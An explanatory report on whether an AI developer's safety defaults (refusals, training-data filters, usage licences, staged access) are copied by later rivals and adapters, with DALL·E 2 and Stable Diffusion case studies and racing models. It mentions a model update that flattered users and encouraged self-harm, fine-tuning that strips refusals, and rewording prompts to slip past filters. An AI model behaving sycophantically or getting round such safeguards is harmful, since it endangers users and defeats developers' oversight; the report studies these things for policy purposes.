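# Whether a first release's safety defaults carry over to followers

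## What a safety default is and what counts as carrying over

An organisation that releases a new kind of AI system to the public has to decide what the system will refuse to do, what users may do with it and how much to publish about its risks. A safety default is a protective choice of this kind that applies unless someone changes it. The first deployer is the organisation that first makes a new AI capability available to users, and a follower is anyone who later offers a comparable capability. Image generators and chat assistants have both gone through this sequence since 2022, with the first followers arriving within months.

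Some people think the first deployer sets the norm, because its refusals shape what customers, journalists and regulators expect of the next product, and because other companies can borrow its policy texts. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) lends this view some support. Klyman collected the usage policies of 30 developers, saw norms beginning to emerge, and noted that developers of downloadable models often have identical policies because they reuse the same licence.

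The opposing view is that followers win users by refusing less, and that a default means little once people can download a capable model and alter it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI systems, argues that after a download, the model's safety at release matters less than whether anyone can still control what others turn it into.

### Four releases, 2022 to 2023

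Much of the evidence comes from four systems. OpenAI's DALL·E 2, which turns a written description into an image, and its chat assistant ChatGPT ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. Stability AI's Stable Diffusion and Meta's LLaMA reached users as weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. Anyone who has the weights can run and change the model without asking its developer. A model is called open-weight if the public can download its weights.

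- April 2022: OpenAI begins showing DALL·E 2 to a limited number of trusted users. In May it starts admitting up to 1,000 more each week, as it reported in its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022).
- 20 July 2022: OpenAI starts inviting a million people from the waitlist, a step it announced in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022).
- 22 August 2022: Stability AI releases Stable Diffusion to everyone. For the programmer Willison (2022), the crucial difference from DALL·E was that the company had released the whole model.
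- 28 September 2022: OpenAI drops the DALL·E waitlist.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT as a free research preview.
- 24 February 2023: Meta announces its first LLaMA language models in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023). SiliconANGLE (2023) reported a non-commercial licence and case-by-case access for researchers, which Meta presented as a guard against misuse.
- March 2023: LLaMA leaks, by VentureBeat's dating. The full model appeared online within days of its release to researchers, according to Senator Hawley's office in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023).

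### The layers of a default

A developer can build protection into a model by removing training data that would teach it something harmful, such as explicit images or detailed virology. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes an effort to filter the most explicit sexual and violent images out of the image generator's training data. Such filtering can last well because nobody can simply switch back on an ability that the model never acquired. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence, it can be ten times as effective as later defences at preventing hostile fine-tuning, which is further training meant to make a finished model harmful. However, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that filtering works for whole fields of technical knowledge but not for simpler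 tendencies, such as toxicity or a readiness to refuse.

A refusal is a model declining a request because its developer trained it to treat such requests as harmful. OpenAI (2022) described the training method when it launched ChatGPT. Human trainers wrote example conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative replies from the model. OpenAI trained a second model on those rankings to score replies, and used the scores to adjust ChatGPT over several rounds. The resulting behavior is stored in the model's weights, mixed in with everything else the model has learned. Anyone who receives the weights therefore gets the refusals too, but can also train them away.

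Filters are separate programs that run alongside the model. ChatGPT launched with one that could warn about or block some unsafe content, independently of the model's refusals. DALL·E 3 had several. One classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) checked the user's messages, blocklists caught particular words, a rewriting step removed the names of public figures, and another classifier checked the finished image. OpenAI combined them because a user who cannot ask for blood can ask for "red liquid", which gets past a check on the words but may not get past a check on the image.

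Other defaults exist only as text. A usage policy sets binding terms on what users may not do with a model. A model card, published with the model, states its intended uses, limits and test results. Klyman stresses that it is not an enforceable contract. A system card is a longer report on a deployed system's risks, tests and safeguards. A safety framework is a company's published plan for which safeguards dangerous capabilities require. Under OpenAI's, for instance, a model that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm needs security controls before release. The texts and the technical layers often address the same harms. Klyman points out that the harms Meta tried to reduce when training Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA, correspond to the uses Llama 2's licence forbids.

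A developer also chooses how much access to give. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a scale from models no outsider can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to downloadable weights and then to weights, data and code without restrictions on use. Developers can move towards openness later but cannot move back. In April 2025 OpenAI reverted an update to GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, after outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over three million downloads a month, which the company has no reliable way to recall.

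A download separates these layers from one another:

| Layer | On the developer's servers | After download |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Applies to every user | Travels inside the weights; hardest to undo |
| Trained refusals | Apply to every user | Travel inside the weights; further training can remove them |
| Filters around the model | Developer runs and updates them | Stay behind, or come as extra code that users can switch off |
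| Usage policy | Developer can suspend accounts | Travels as licence text; developer cannot see most use |
| Published documentation | Developer can revise it | Travels as text, if people keep it with the model |
| Limits on access | Developer can vet, restrict or withdraw | End for that copy |

The host of a model can also limit how fast people use it, investigate abuse and discontinue the service. The MAIAM proposal counts all these controls as lost once a copy leaves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, go further and call safety training the only mitigation that still applies after release, which is slightly too strong because they also rank data filtering among the most durable defences available. They caution, though, that a user can supply the filtered knowledge when using the model, for example by connecting it to a document search.

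### Rivals and adapters

A rival that builds a comparable model independently inherits nothing automatically from the first deployer. Someone at the rival company has to decide which requests the model refuses, pay for the training and write the policy. The first deployer's choices can therefore reach a rival only through people: staff who read the published documents, customers who expect the same treatment, and officials who ask why one product refuses and another does not.

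An adapter starts from released weights and produces a derivative model by altering, merging or compressing them. Inertia here instead favors carrying defaults over, because even an adapter with no interest in safety will pass on whatever refusals and effects of data filtering the weights contain. This isn't guaranteed, though. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can unintentionally weaken refusals.

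Adapters may also inherit legal duties. Stable Diffusion came with a behavioural-use licence, which forbids listed uses of a model and its derivatives. This licence, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), requires anyone who distributes a modified version to pass on at least the original restrictions. It counts distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, as making a derivative. A company that distils is somewhere between the two kinds of follower, since it trains its own model but that model may still learn to refuse what the original refuses.

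An organisation can occupy more than one position. Stability AI was a rival to OpenAI in August 2022, and from the day it released its model, it was also the source of a model that thousands of outsiders could adapt.

### Four outcomes

A follower may keep a default in practice, keep it on paper only, weaken it or remove it.

Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, kept a default in practice when it staged the release of GLM-5.3. OpenAI had taken this approach with the much earlier DALL·E 2, and Tse and colleagues describe a similar sequence for GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model first in controlled settings, then Z.AI widened access, and it released the full weights only after safety evaluations. Z.AI co-wrote that description, so this is the company's own account.

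A safety default can remain in a licence without preventing the use it prohibits. Meta's licence terms prohibited military applications, but people allegedly used the models for military purposes anyway. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight models, concludes that legal terms provide little practical security after the weights are public. Hosted services have a milder form of this problem because, as Klyman found, developers rarely disclose how they enforce their policies.

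Stable Diffusion's image filter is an example of weakening. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described a safety classifier that was on by default and whose settings users could readily adjust, whereas DALL·E 2 users could not adjust OpenAI's filters. Stable Diffusion also launched without DALL·E 2's filters against images of public figures, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022), so that protection was dropped entirely. Because one product can weaken one default and drop another, each default needs its own classification.

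The removal of safety defaults is clearest among adapters. Casper and colleagues describe a large supply of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable the safeguards. A safeguard-stripped model is a derivative model altered so that it no longer refuses requests.

Whether a safety default counts as carried over depends on which version of the first product is used for comparison, because defaults can change between versions. Between DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its data filters for sexual and violent images, replacing broad filters with narrower ones, partly because the broad filters had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women. A rival that copied the later product would look lax compared with the earlier one. Comparing only the training data would also miss the classifiers that OpenAI built to inspect finished images.

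### The counterfactual test

A safety default carries over when a follower keeps it because the first deployer had it, and not for some independent reason. To test this, we would need to know whether the follower would have made the same choice if the first deployer had chosen otherwise. We cannot observe that, and resemblance between two products is not enough to show carry-over, because both may be responding to the same outside pressure.

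Law is the clearest example of such pressure. China's interim rules of July 2023 require providers of generative AI to act against illegal use, and regulatory guidance from February 2024 lists 31 risks that developers must prohibit. Two Chinese assistants may therefore refuse the same political request without their developers having copied each other or ChatGPT. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their usage policies, which gives each developer a reason to have one. Large customers can have a similar effect by writing the same conditions into every contract, as can an app store that bars sexual images from every app it carries.

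Political pressure is harder to classify. In June 2023 two US senators wrote to Meta about the LLaMA leak (Senator Hawley's office, 2023). They complained that LLaMA would write a note in which a swindler poses as someone's son in need of money, while ChatGPT would decline. If Meta had then added refusals to placate Congress, the immediate cause would have been political pressure. But the senators were comparing LLaMA with ChatGPT, and their complaint would have been much weaker if ChatGPT had not refused. The added refusals would therefore count as indirect carry-over, whereas a response to a law that was not influenced by the first deployer would not.

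A follower that shares an unusual prohibition with the first deployer, in the same words, is better evidence of copying than one that shares an obvious prohibition. Of the 30 usage policies in Klyman's sample, 26 explicitly prohibit misinformation and 26 prohibit harassment, but any cautious lawyer might have included these without copying another policy. Only seven policies explicitly mention weapons, and only four mention plagiarism.

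Four kinds of evidence can help show whether a default carried over. Timing is evidence when a default appears in a follower's product soon after the first deployer's and before any law required it. Shared wording can show that someone copied a text, but not that anyone applies it. Researchers are also developing tools to infer whether one model is a fine-tuned or distilled version of another. A positive result would point to inherited behaviour, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that mapping the open-weight ecosystem this way would take large projects. The fourth kind is the reasons companies give for their defaults.

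A company's stated reason for a decision and the timing of that decision can suggest different explanations. In *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), OpenAI said it ended the waitlist because experience with real users had let it improve its safety systems. The announcement came 37 days after Stable Diffusion became available for anyone to download, so that release may also have influenced the decision. Both explanations may be true, and the dates alone can't show how much each contributed. Z.AI kept a cautious release practice for GLM-5.3, but its recorded reason is the model's potential for misuse, with no mention of any earlier company's example. It is therefore unproven that the practice carried over from an earlier release, even though the default persisted.

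### What a short lead can buy

If a careful developer is a few months ahead of its competitors, how it should use those months depends partly on whether followers will copy its safety defaults. A strict default slows the launch, annoys some users and may send them elsewhere. If followers copy it, it also protects people who never use the developer's own product, and continues to do so after the lead is gone. Otherwise, it protects the developer's own users, but it protects everyone else only until a comparable system appears without it. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones.

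How much copying is enough depends on the harm. For accidental harms, such as a chatbot giving bad advice to someone in distress, the useful measure is average coverage, the share of all use covered by a given default. Every large rival that adopts the default helps, even if some do not. A determined criminal will look for the least protected model that is still capable enough for the purpose, so it makes little difference how many other products refuse. The criminal does not need much skill either. Tse and colleagues note that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for ordinary users to run, although the largest models still need computing power that few people have.

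A developer worried mainly about the second kind of harm may therefore get more from measures that work even if no one copies them. For example, giving security teams early access, as with GLM-5.3, gives them time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get a less guarded model.

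## Why a follower would copy a safeguard or drop it

Giving defenders early access works whether or not rivals do the same. Most other defaults reach the wider public only if followers adopt them, and each follower will weigh a safeguard's benefits against its drawbacks. Several of those drawbacks are smaller for a follower because another developer went first.

### Reasons to copy

A follower usually spends less on a safeguard than its inventor did. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that a company entering a market late can free-ride on the front-runner's research, and that it also knows more about the market and what regulators will want.

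OpenAI published much of what its rivals needed to train a chat assistant. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described how they made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors. Training the largest version took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (one is a quadrillion operations a second for a day), less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3, the model they started from. InstructGPT still complied with harmful requests. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the same technique could teach a model to refuse, but left that for later. A rival could therefore learn from the paper how to train refusals, but had to work out which requests to refuse from OpenAI's policies and products.

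The same paper discusses the "alignment tax", the performance a model loses on other tasks because of this kind of training. Ouyang and colleagues warned that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption", and they removed most of the loss by mixing some of the original training back in. By that reasoning, a safeguard spreads more easily if it doesn't make the rest of the product worse.

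Followers also copy because they don't know what the public or the courts will accept. DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, a sociology article first published in 1983, asked "why there is such startling homogeneity of organizational forms and practices". They identified three sources of similarity. The first is coercion, which comes from political influence and an organisation's need to look legitimate. The second is imitation, a standard response to uncertainty. The third is professional norms, which spread as an occupation becomes a profession with its own ideas of good practice.

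Coercion, imitation and professional norms could all influence an AI company. The senators who held up ChatGPT as a standard for Meta were applying political pressure, which is a form of coercion. A start-up unsure whether its image generator should depict living politicians can imitate OpenAI, and point to OpenAI if anyone complains. A safety researcher who changes jobs may bring professional norms along, expecting the new employer to test models as the old one did. Imitation always counts as carry-over, but coercion and professional norms count only if the officials or the profession took their standard from the first deployer.

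DiMaggio and Powell also argue that the state and the professions now do more than market competition to make organisations alike. If so, a company may adopt a safeguard because it looks responsible, whether or not it works. Such a company has more reason to copy what outsiders can see, such as a policy text, than to pay for the enforcement behind it.

These norms can spread between companies through staff who change jobs and through shared institutions. Askell worked on both of the OpenAI papers above and had moved to Anthropic, a rival developer, by the time the second came out. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) reports that the forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 but has published few details of how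 it works. Outside auditors could have a similar effect if they bring the same checklist to several companies, but none of these channels reaches someone altering a downloaded model at home.

A follower may also copy a safeguard because it fears scandal. Askell and colleagues set out the standard economic argument that buyers who can tell how safe a product is will avoid an unsafe one or pay less for it, and that its maker also risks lawsuits, new regulation and a damaged reputation. Business customers should be especially wary, since a bank is publicly embarrassed if its chatbot insults people. But Askell and colleagues doubt that buyers can judge a complex model's safety, and much of the harm falls on people who never bought it.

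### The race to the top

Anthropic has built a strategy on these incentives. Its *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists "Ignite a race to the top on safety" among the company's values, so that developers have to compete to build the safest systems, and adds that the market agrees. In TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei likewise argued that the company's way of competing commercially can start such a race.

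Anthropic (2026) says it published a safety framework in September 2023 hoping that other companies would introduce similar ones, which might then become voluntary industry standards or inform laws. It reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. The timing is consistent with copying, but Anthropic is judging its own influence, and all three companies faced the same political attention that year.

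*Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, accepts that competition can improve safety but argues that pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that nobody acts unsafely. Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic's. A delay like that is a nuisance when a default is meant to protect most users, but the slowest company matters most when the aim is to keep a dangerous capability away from everybody. The race puts the least pressure on companies that don't care about their reputation for safety.

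### Reasons to drop

The most obvious drawback of a safeguard is lost users. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured this from existing chat logs. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and answer a nearly identical one later. Kireyev compared such cases among risky prompts, checking whether the user sent another message after the model's first reply. The logs covered 15 models, some in two separate pools of conversations, and gave 13 precise estimates. In seven of these, a refusal cut the share of users who continued by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect.

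That harms some products but perhaps not others. Kireyev also can't determine whether the user cancelled an account or went to a competitor, because the method stops at the next message. An earlier study by Pasch (2025), which Kireyev summarises, used about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. Models won 36 per cent of contests when they answered and 8 per cent when they refused on ethical grounds. Pasch did not adjust for other differences between the refused and answered requests, so some of the gap may have another cause.

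A follower can reduce the annoyance of refusals without dropping the safeguard. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding an explanation raised users' average satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 when refusals were rare. Their average satisfaction across all replies was still slightly below that of users who met no refusals. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), also a user study, found that users reacted worst to flat refusals and least badly to partial compliance, where the model helps with some of the request. A follower may therefore be tempted to weaken a default a little. Whether that weakens the protection depends on which part of the request the model still answers.

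Some business customers want fewer refusals too. Kireyev mentions companion apps and role-play platforms, whose users often submit risky content. These businesses typically rent a model through a fixed interface and cannot adjust its refusals, so one that is losing users over them has to change supplier. A supplier to banks and a supplier to role-play apps could face opposite demands.

Being permissive also helps a small company stand out. Suppose a leading assistant has 60 million users and 2 per cent of them want something it refuses. The leader would lose little by disappointing those 1.2 million people, but winning them would double the user base of a start-up that already has 1.2 million. As more large companies copy the leader's refusal, these users have fewer alternatives, so a start-up can profit more by dropping the safeguard.

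Other developers object to the safeguards on principle. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged the basis for this view in 2022, when they wrote that restricting large models to a few organisations excludes most people from the technology. Hosting a model and controlling its use prevents some misuse but concentrates power, because the host decides which uses to allow. A developer who thinks users should make that decision will see an adjustable filter as an improvement, even if copying the original safeguards becomes cheaper.

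Finally, some followers, such as an anonymous person who posts an altered model online, have no reputation to lose and may be impossible to sue. A company can be sued, but Askell and colleagues note that it may give too little weight to a catastrophe if the damages would exceed what it could pay.

### A follower's calculation

An invented example shows how these reasons combine. A follower expects scandals to cost it 5 units without a certain safeguard and 1 unit with it, so the safeguard saves 4. The safeguard would also drive away customers worth 2, which leaves a net benefit of 2. Designing it from scratch would cost 3 and copying it costs 1, so the follower gains from the safeguard only by copying it.

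| Choice | Scandal cost avoided | Custom lost | Cost of obtaining the safeguard | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower copies | 4 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Follower invents | 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Anonymous adapter copies | 0 | 2 | 1 | −3 |

A follower may copy a safeguard that it would never have invented. This is carry-over in the strict sense, since the follower has the safeguard only because the first deployer made it easy to adopt. The first deployer may have invented it because it had more to lose from a scandal, or because it cared about preventing the harm for its own sake.

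Whether the first deployer's example leads a follower to adopt a safeguard depends on how much business the safeguard loses. If the loss is less than 1 unit, the follower would have invented the safeguard anyway, and the first deployer deserves no credit. If the loss is more than 3 units, the follower would not copy it. Carry-over happens only between those two figures, so the first deployer's example makes the most difference for moderately unpopular safeguards.

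The anonymous adapter would lose nothing from a scandal, so copying the safeguard would only lose it 2 units of business, even if copying were free. Someone who starts from weights already trained to refuse must do some work to remove the refusals and none to keep them. That person may leave them in through inertia, but only while removing them would take more effort than the lost business is worth.

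### When companies are racing

In the example, each company decides alone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models decisions that affect one another. Several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works properly instead of causing a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it is indifferent to who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

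If every team can see the others' capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team. To overtake, the second team must set its safety below the leader's by more than the lead, which raises the chance of disaster if it wins. The leader can raise its own safety only until overtaking becomes worthwhile for the second team. In the model, that level is the lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6. To win, the second team would have to drop its safety to about 0.3, giving it a 0.3 chance of success. It values letting the leader win at 0.3 too (0.6 times one half), so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.3.

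Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. Each team then chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), again capped at 1, where *µ* is the top of the range of possible capabilities, *e* is the enmity and *n* is the number of teams. If *µ* and *e* are both 1, each team chooses 0.5 when there are two teams and 0.2 when there are five. In the model, adding teams usually increases the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal.

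The model best suits safety defaults that slow a company down, such as months of testing before release or a slow expansion of access. It suits refusal training less well, because that takes little computing by comparison, if Ouyang and colleagues' figures are a guide. The model also leaves out customers who prefer safe products and the possibility of copying a safeguard with little effort. Askell and colleagues add that a race for AI may have no end point, and that coming first may be worth less than it seems because arriving late has advantages. A smaller first-mover advantage would give companies less reason to cut safety for speed.

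### When companies could cooperate

Askell and colleagues treat a race to the bottom as a collective action problem, in which every company would prefer that all were careful but each expects to do better by being less careful. A company's decision depends on the probability *p* that its rival will be careful and on its payoffs when both are careful (*a*), only the company is (*b*), only the rival is (*c*), or neither is (*d*). Being careful has the higher expected payoff when *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

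In an invented example, a company gets 4 if both it and its rival are careful (*a*), 0 if only it is careful (*b*), 3 if only its rival is careful (*c*) and 1 if neither is (*d*). The company should be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to be careful too. If *b* rises to 0.5, that threshold falls to about 33 per cent. But if *c* rises to 5, the company would cut corners even if it were certain that its rival would be careful. Only a change in the payoffs, for example through liability or regulation, would help.

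A first deployer can influence several of these quantities. By publishing how a safeguard works and how little burden it adds, it shows rivals that being careful is bearable and gives them some reason to expect it to stay careful. Askell and colleagues stress that openness about intentions and actions can build trust, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing about capabilities usually makes a race more dangerous. These points are compatible, because a company could publish its refusal rules and test procedures without revealing exactly how far behind its rivals are. A detailed report on a model's dangerous abilities, however, would reveal something about both the company's safety practices and its capabilities.

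Trust can also decline. In 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development. One reason, according to an executive, was that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

Companies could try to agree on common safeguards, but Felstead warns that the risk of an antitrust investigation may deter them, even when the agreement would benefit the public. A joint decision to pause development, for instance, could look like competitors agreeing to restrict output. Copying a published safeguard requires no agreement, so this risk is less likely to deter a follower.

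### Average coverage and the weakest available model

Suppose enough companies copy a safeguard to make average coverage high. For example, three assistants have 60, 25 and 15 per cent of the market. The first introduced the safeguard and applies it to all relevant use, the second copied it but applies it to nine-tenths of that use, and the third dropped it. Average coverage, weighted by market share, is 0.60 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0, or 82.5 per cent. But a determined misuser can still avoid the safeguard by using the third assistant, provided its model is capable enough.

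Improving one measure may not improve the other. If the second company fixed its gaps, average coverage would rise to 85 per cent, but the determined misuser would be unaffected. If the third company applied the safeguard as well as the second does, coverage would reach 96 per cent and the misuser would have to find a way around the safeguard. But that would help only until a fourth model appeared without it. Even a tiny one could immediately become the weakest available model while hardly changing average coverage.

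Strictness can also lower average coverage if it leads users to switch assistants. If 5 per cent of the market moved from the first assistant to the third because of refusals, coverage would fall from 82.5 to 77.5 per cent, even though the first company's own safeguard would look as good as before.

Average safeguard coverage across models matters most for accidental harms, such as a dangerous answer about mixing medicines or a sexual image shown to a child. With a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid, a single success could outweigh thousands of effective refusals by other models, so the weakest available model matters most.

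Many kinds of misuse fall in between. When a familiar app refuses to make fake nude images, a teenager who wants one of a classmate may give up, but someone who sells them will probably look for another tool.

### Whether inconvenience is enough

The teenager example raises a reasonable objection to worrying about the weakest model. Most misusers may be lazy, impulsive, or unaware of where to find an unprotected model, so a safeguard on the popular products could stop them even though alternatives exist.

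In an invented example, 1,000 would-be misusers are spread across the three assistants in proportion to their market shares. The safeguard stops 825 at the first attempt. If four-fifths of those give up, that removes 660, and the other 165 move to the third assistant. Another 175 meet no refusal at the first attempt: 150 on the third assistant and 25 who slip through gaps in the second. Misuse falls from 1,000 cases to 340. That would be a great improvement for petty fraud or harassment, but it is much less reassuring for mass killing, because the people who give up first are likely to be the least committed.

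The share of users who give up after a refusal is unknown. Kireyev's results show that some stop, but prompts had to register only slightly on a moderation test to be included, and many of the people writing them may have had innocent purposes. In one group of conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, refusals seemed to make users 8.2 percentage points more likely to continue. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect, and Kireyev attributes it to persistent users who tried the refused request again. Researchers also can't tell from a single company's logs whether a user who left made the same request in another product.

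## Image generators since 2022

Stable Diffusion came out four months after OpenAI first showed DALL·E 2. It drew comparable pictures with far fewer restrictions, so people who disliked DALL·E 2's refusals could use it instead. Because the two releases were close in time and ability, comparing them shows which of OpenAI's precautions a follower adopted.

### DALL·E 2's original defaults

OpenAI limited access to DALL·E 2 with a waitlist and also filtered the model's training data. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains how the company trained classifiers to find violent and sexual pictures among hundreds of millions of captioned images, then removed those pictures before training the model. Engineers started with a few hundred examples for each category and had people label the pictures that were hardest to classify. They preferred removing harmless pictures to keeping bad ones, because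 they could train the model on more data later but would struggle to make it forget what it had learned. The filters removed about 5 per cent of the data, and most of those images broke no rule.

To test its data filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered copy produced less explicit and graphic content. But for the prompt "a ceo" it showed almost only men, while the unfiltered copy showed men more often than women. The filters had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14 per cent and of "man" by only 6 per cent. OpenAI compensated by giving more weight in training to the kinds of image that the filters had made scarcer, which reduced both changes to about 1 per cent. A rival that copied the filters would have needed the same correction to avoid the added bias.

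OpenAI also applied checks when people used the system. By July 2022, according to *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, OpenAI was rejecting uploaded photos with realistic faces and attempts to create the likeness of celebrities or politicians. It blocked prompts that broke its content policy and used both software and staff to monitor for misuse. A row of coloured squares in the corner of each picture identified it as DALL·E's work to viewers who knew what the squares meant.

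Few early users seem to have caused trouble. In May OpenAI reported that its systems had flagged less than 0.05 per cent of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and that reviewers confirmed about 30 per cent of the flagged images as violations, or at most about 1.5 in every 10,000 images. This figure is a poor guide to what the general public would have done with the same model, because these users had waited for access and could lose it, and because it leaves out any violations the systems failed to flag.

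OpenAI relaxed several of these limits within months. At first it asked users not to share photorealistic pictures containing faces. It dropped that request during the preview, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* attributed the change to two new safety measures, including a block on public figures, meant to keep real people's faces out of the images. OpenAI's May update linked the original limit to biases in the training data, whereas The Decoder reported a fear of fraud with fake celebrities and politicians. OpenAI lifted the limit before Stable Diffusion's public release, so competition from that model can't explain the change.

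The reasons for the later changes are less clear. On 19 September 2022, four weeks after Stable Diffusion came out, OpenAI began letting users upload and edit photos of real faces. It again cited better safety systems, but competition may also have played a part, as it may have when OpenAI ended the waitlist nine days later.

### What people did with Stable Diffusion

Stability AI did not adopt OpenAI's most durable protection, which was removing explicit images from the training data. It trained its first models on a public collection of web images that still contained adult material, so they could generate nudity from the start. The main technical barrier was an adjustable filter on finished images, separate from the model. The behavioural-use licence prohibited a list of harmful uses but relied largely on users choosing to comply.

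Within weeks, programmers built Stable Diffusion into desktop programs, image-editing plug-ins and paid websites. Some of this work served artists and hobbyists whose only complaints about DALL·E 2 were its price and its queue. Other groups, such as the online community Unstable Diffusion, formed to make pornography. People also trained small add-ons that taught the model a particular face, and shared them on new websites. These sites had no equivalent of OpenAI's block on depicting public figures, and private individuals were equally exposed to having their likenesses used.

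Weak safety defaults could also affect users who had not sought an unfiltered model. Lensa, a phone app that used Stable Diffusion to turn selfies into stylised portraits, became very popular in late 2022. Several women complained that it had given them sexualised or nude portraits they had not requested. Lensa's makers were adapters, and the weights they started from had no strong default against nudity for them to inherit.

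### The stricter version 2

In November 2022 Stability AI moved towards OpenAI's approach by training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data from which it had filtered explicit images, using a very strict threshold. It also replaced the component that interprets prompts, after which the names of artists and celebrities had much less effect on the picture. Emad Mostaque, then its chief executive, defended the filtering by saying that an open model able to draw both children and explicit scenes was too dangerous. Because he gave a separate reason and didn't refer to OpenAI's example, the resemblance to DALL·E 2 doesn't establish that OpenAI's defaults carried over.

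Many users complained angrily that the new model drew bodies badly and that they could no longer imitate artists such as Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy illustrator whose name had become one of the most popular terms in prompts. Two weeks later Stability AI released version 2.1 with a much looser filter, admitting that the earlier filter had removed too many ordinary pictures of people. OpenAI had run into the same problem but corrected for it before the public saw its own model.

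Stability AI also could not recall the earlier weights, so it could offer version 2 only as an alternative to version 1.5. Many people kept using the older version and the add-ons made for it.

### How the hosted services compare

Companies that kept their models on their own servers also made different choices. The table gives each product's main defaults at or soon after release and the most important later changes.

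| Product | Nudity | Real people | Living artists' styles | Provenance mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 (2022) | Filtered from training data and blocked in prompts | Public figures blocked; face uploads blocked until September 2022 | Allowed | Visible coloured squares |
| Stable Diffusion 1 (2022) | Adjustable filter | Allowed | Allowed | Optional invisible watermark |
| Midjourney (2022) | Prohibited | Mostly allowed; some politicians blocked | Allowed | Metadata label, added later |
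| Adobe Firefly (2023) | Blocked | Public figures restricted | Restricted | Signed metadata from launch |
| Google's Imagen (public from 2023) | Blocked | Restricted; images of people paused in Gemini in 2024 | No blanket ban | Invisible watermark |
| xAI's Grok (2024) | Partly allowed; "spicy" mode from 2025 | Allowed; undressing edits restricted in January 2026 | Allowed | Visible logo |

The hosted services agree most on nudity, which DALL·E 2 prohibited and only Grok has allowed. The other companies had reasons to prohibit it that were independent of OpenAI's example. Google announced Imagen in May 2022, a month after DALL·E 2 appeared, and declined to release it because of possible misuse and the biases in its training data. A company that cautious would probably not have offered nudity even if OpenAI had. Adobe sells to businesses, which want pictures they can use in advertisements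 without risking embarrassment or a lawsuit.

Limits on real people have been much less stable, including at OpenAI. In March 2025 the company added image generation to GPT-4o. OpenAI's *GPT-4o image generation system card addendum* describes a model that can produce photorealistic pictures and transform images the user supplies. OpenAI no longer refused every request for an adult public figure and instead let public figures opt out, so a rival that had copied the 2022 rule and kept it would by then have been stricter than OpenAI.

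OpenAI, the first deployer, was initially less strict than Adobe about imitating artists' styles. DALL·E 2 would imitate a living painter on request. Adobe discouraged this when it launched Firefly in March 2023, and OpenAI's DALL·E 3 began declining such requests later that year. Artists had sued Stability AI and Midjourney in January 2023, which gave Adobe and OpenAI a reason to be careful whether or not either was influenced by the other.

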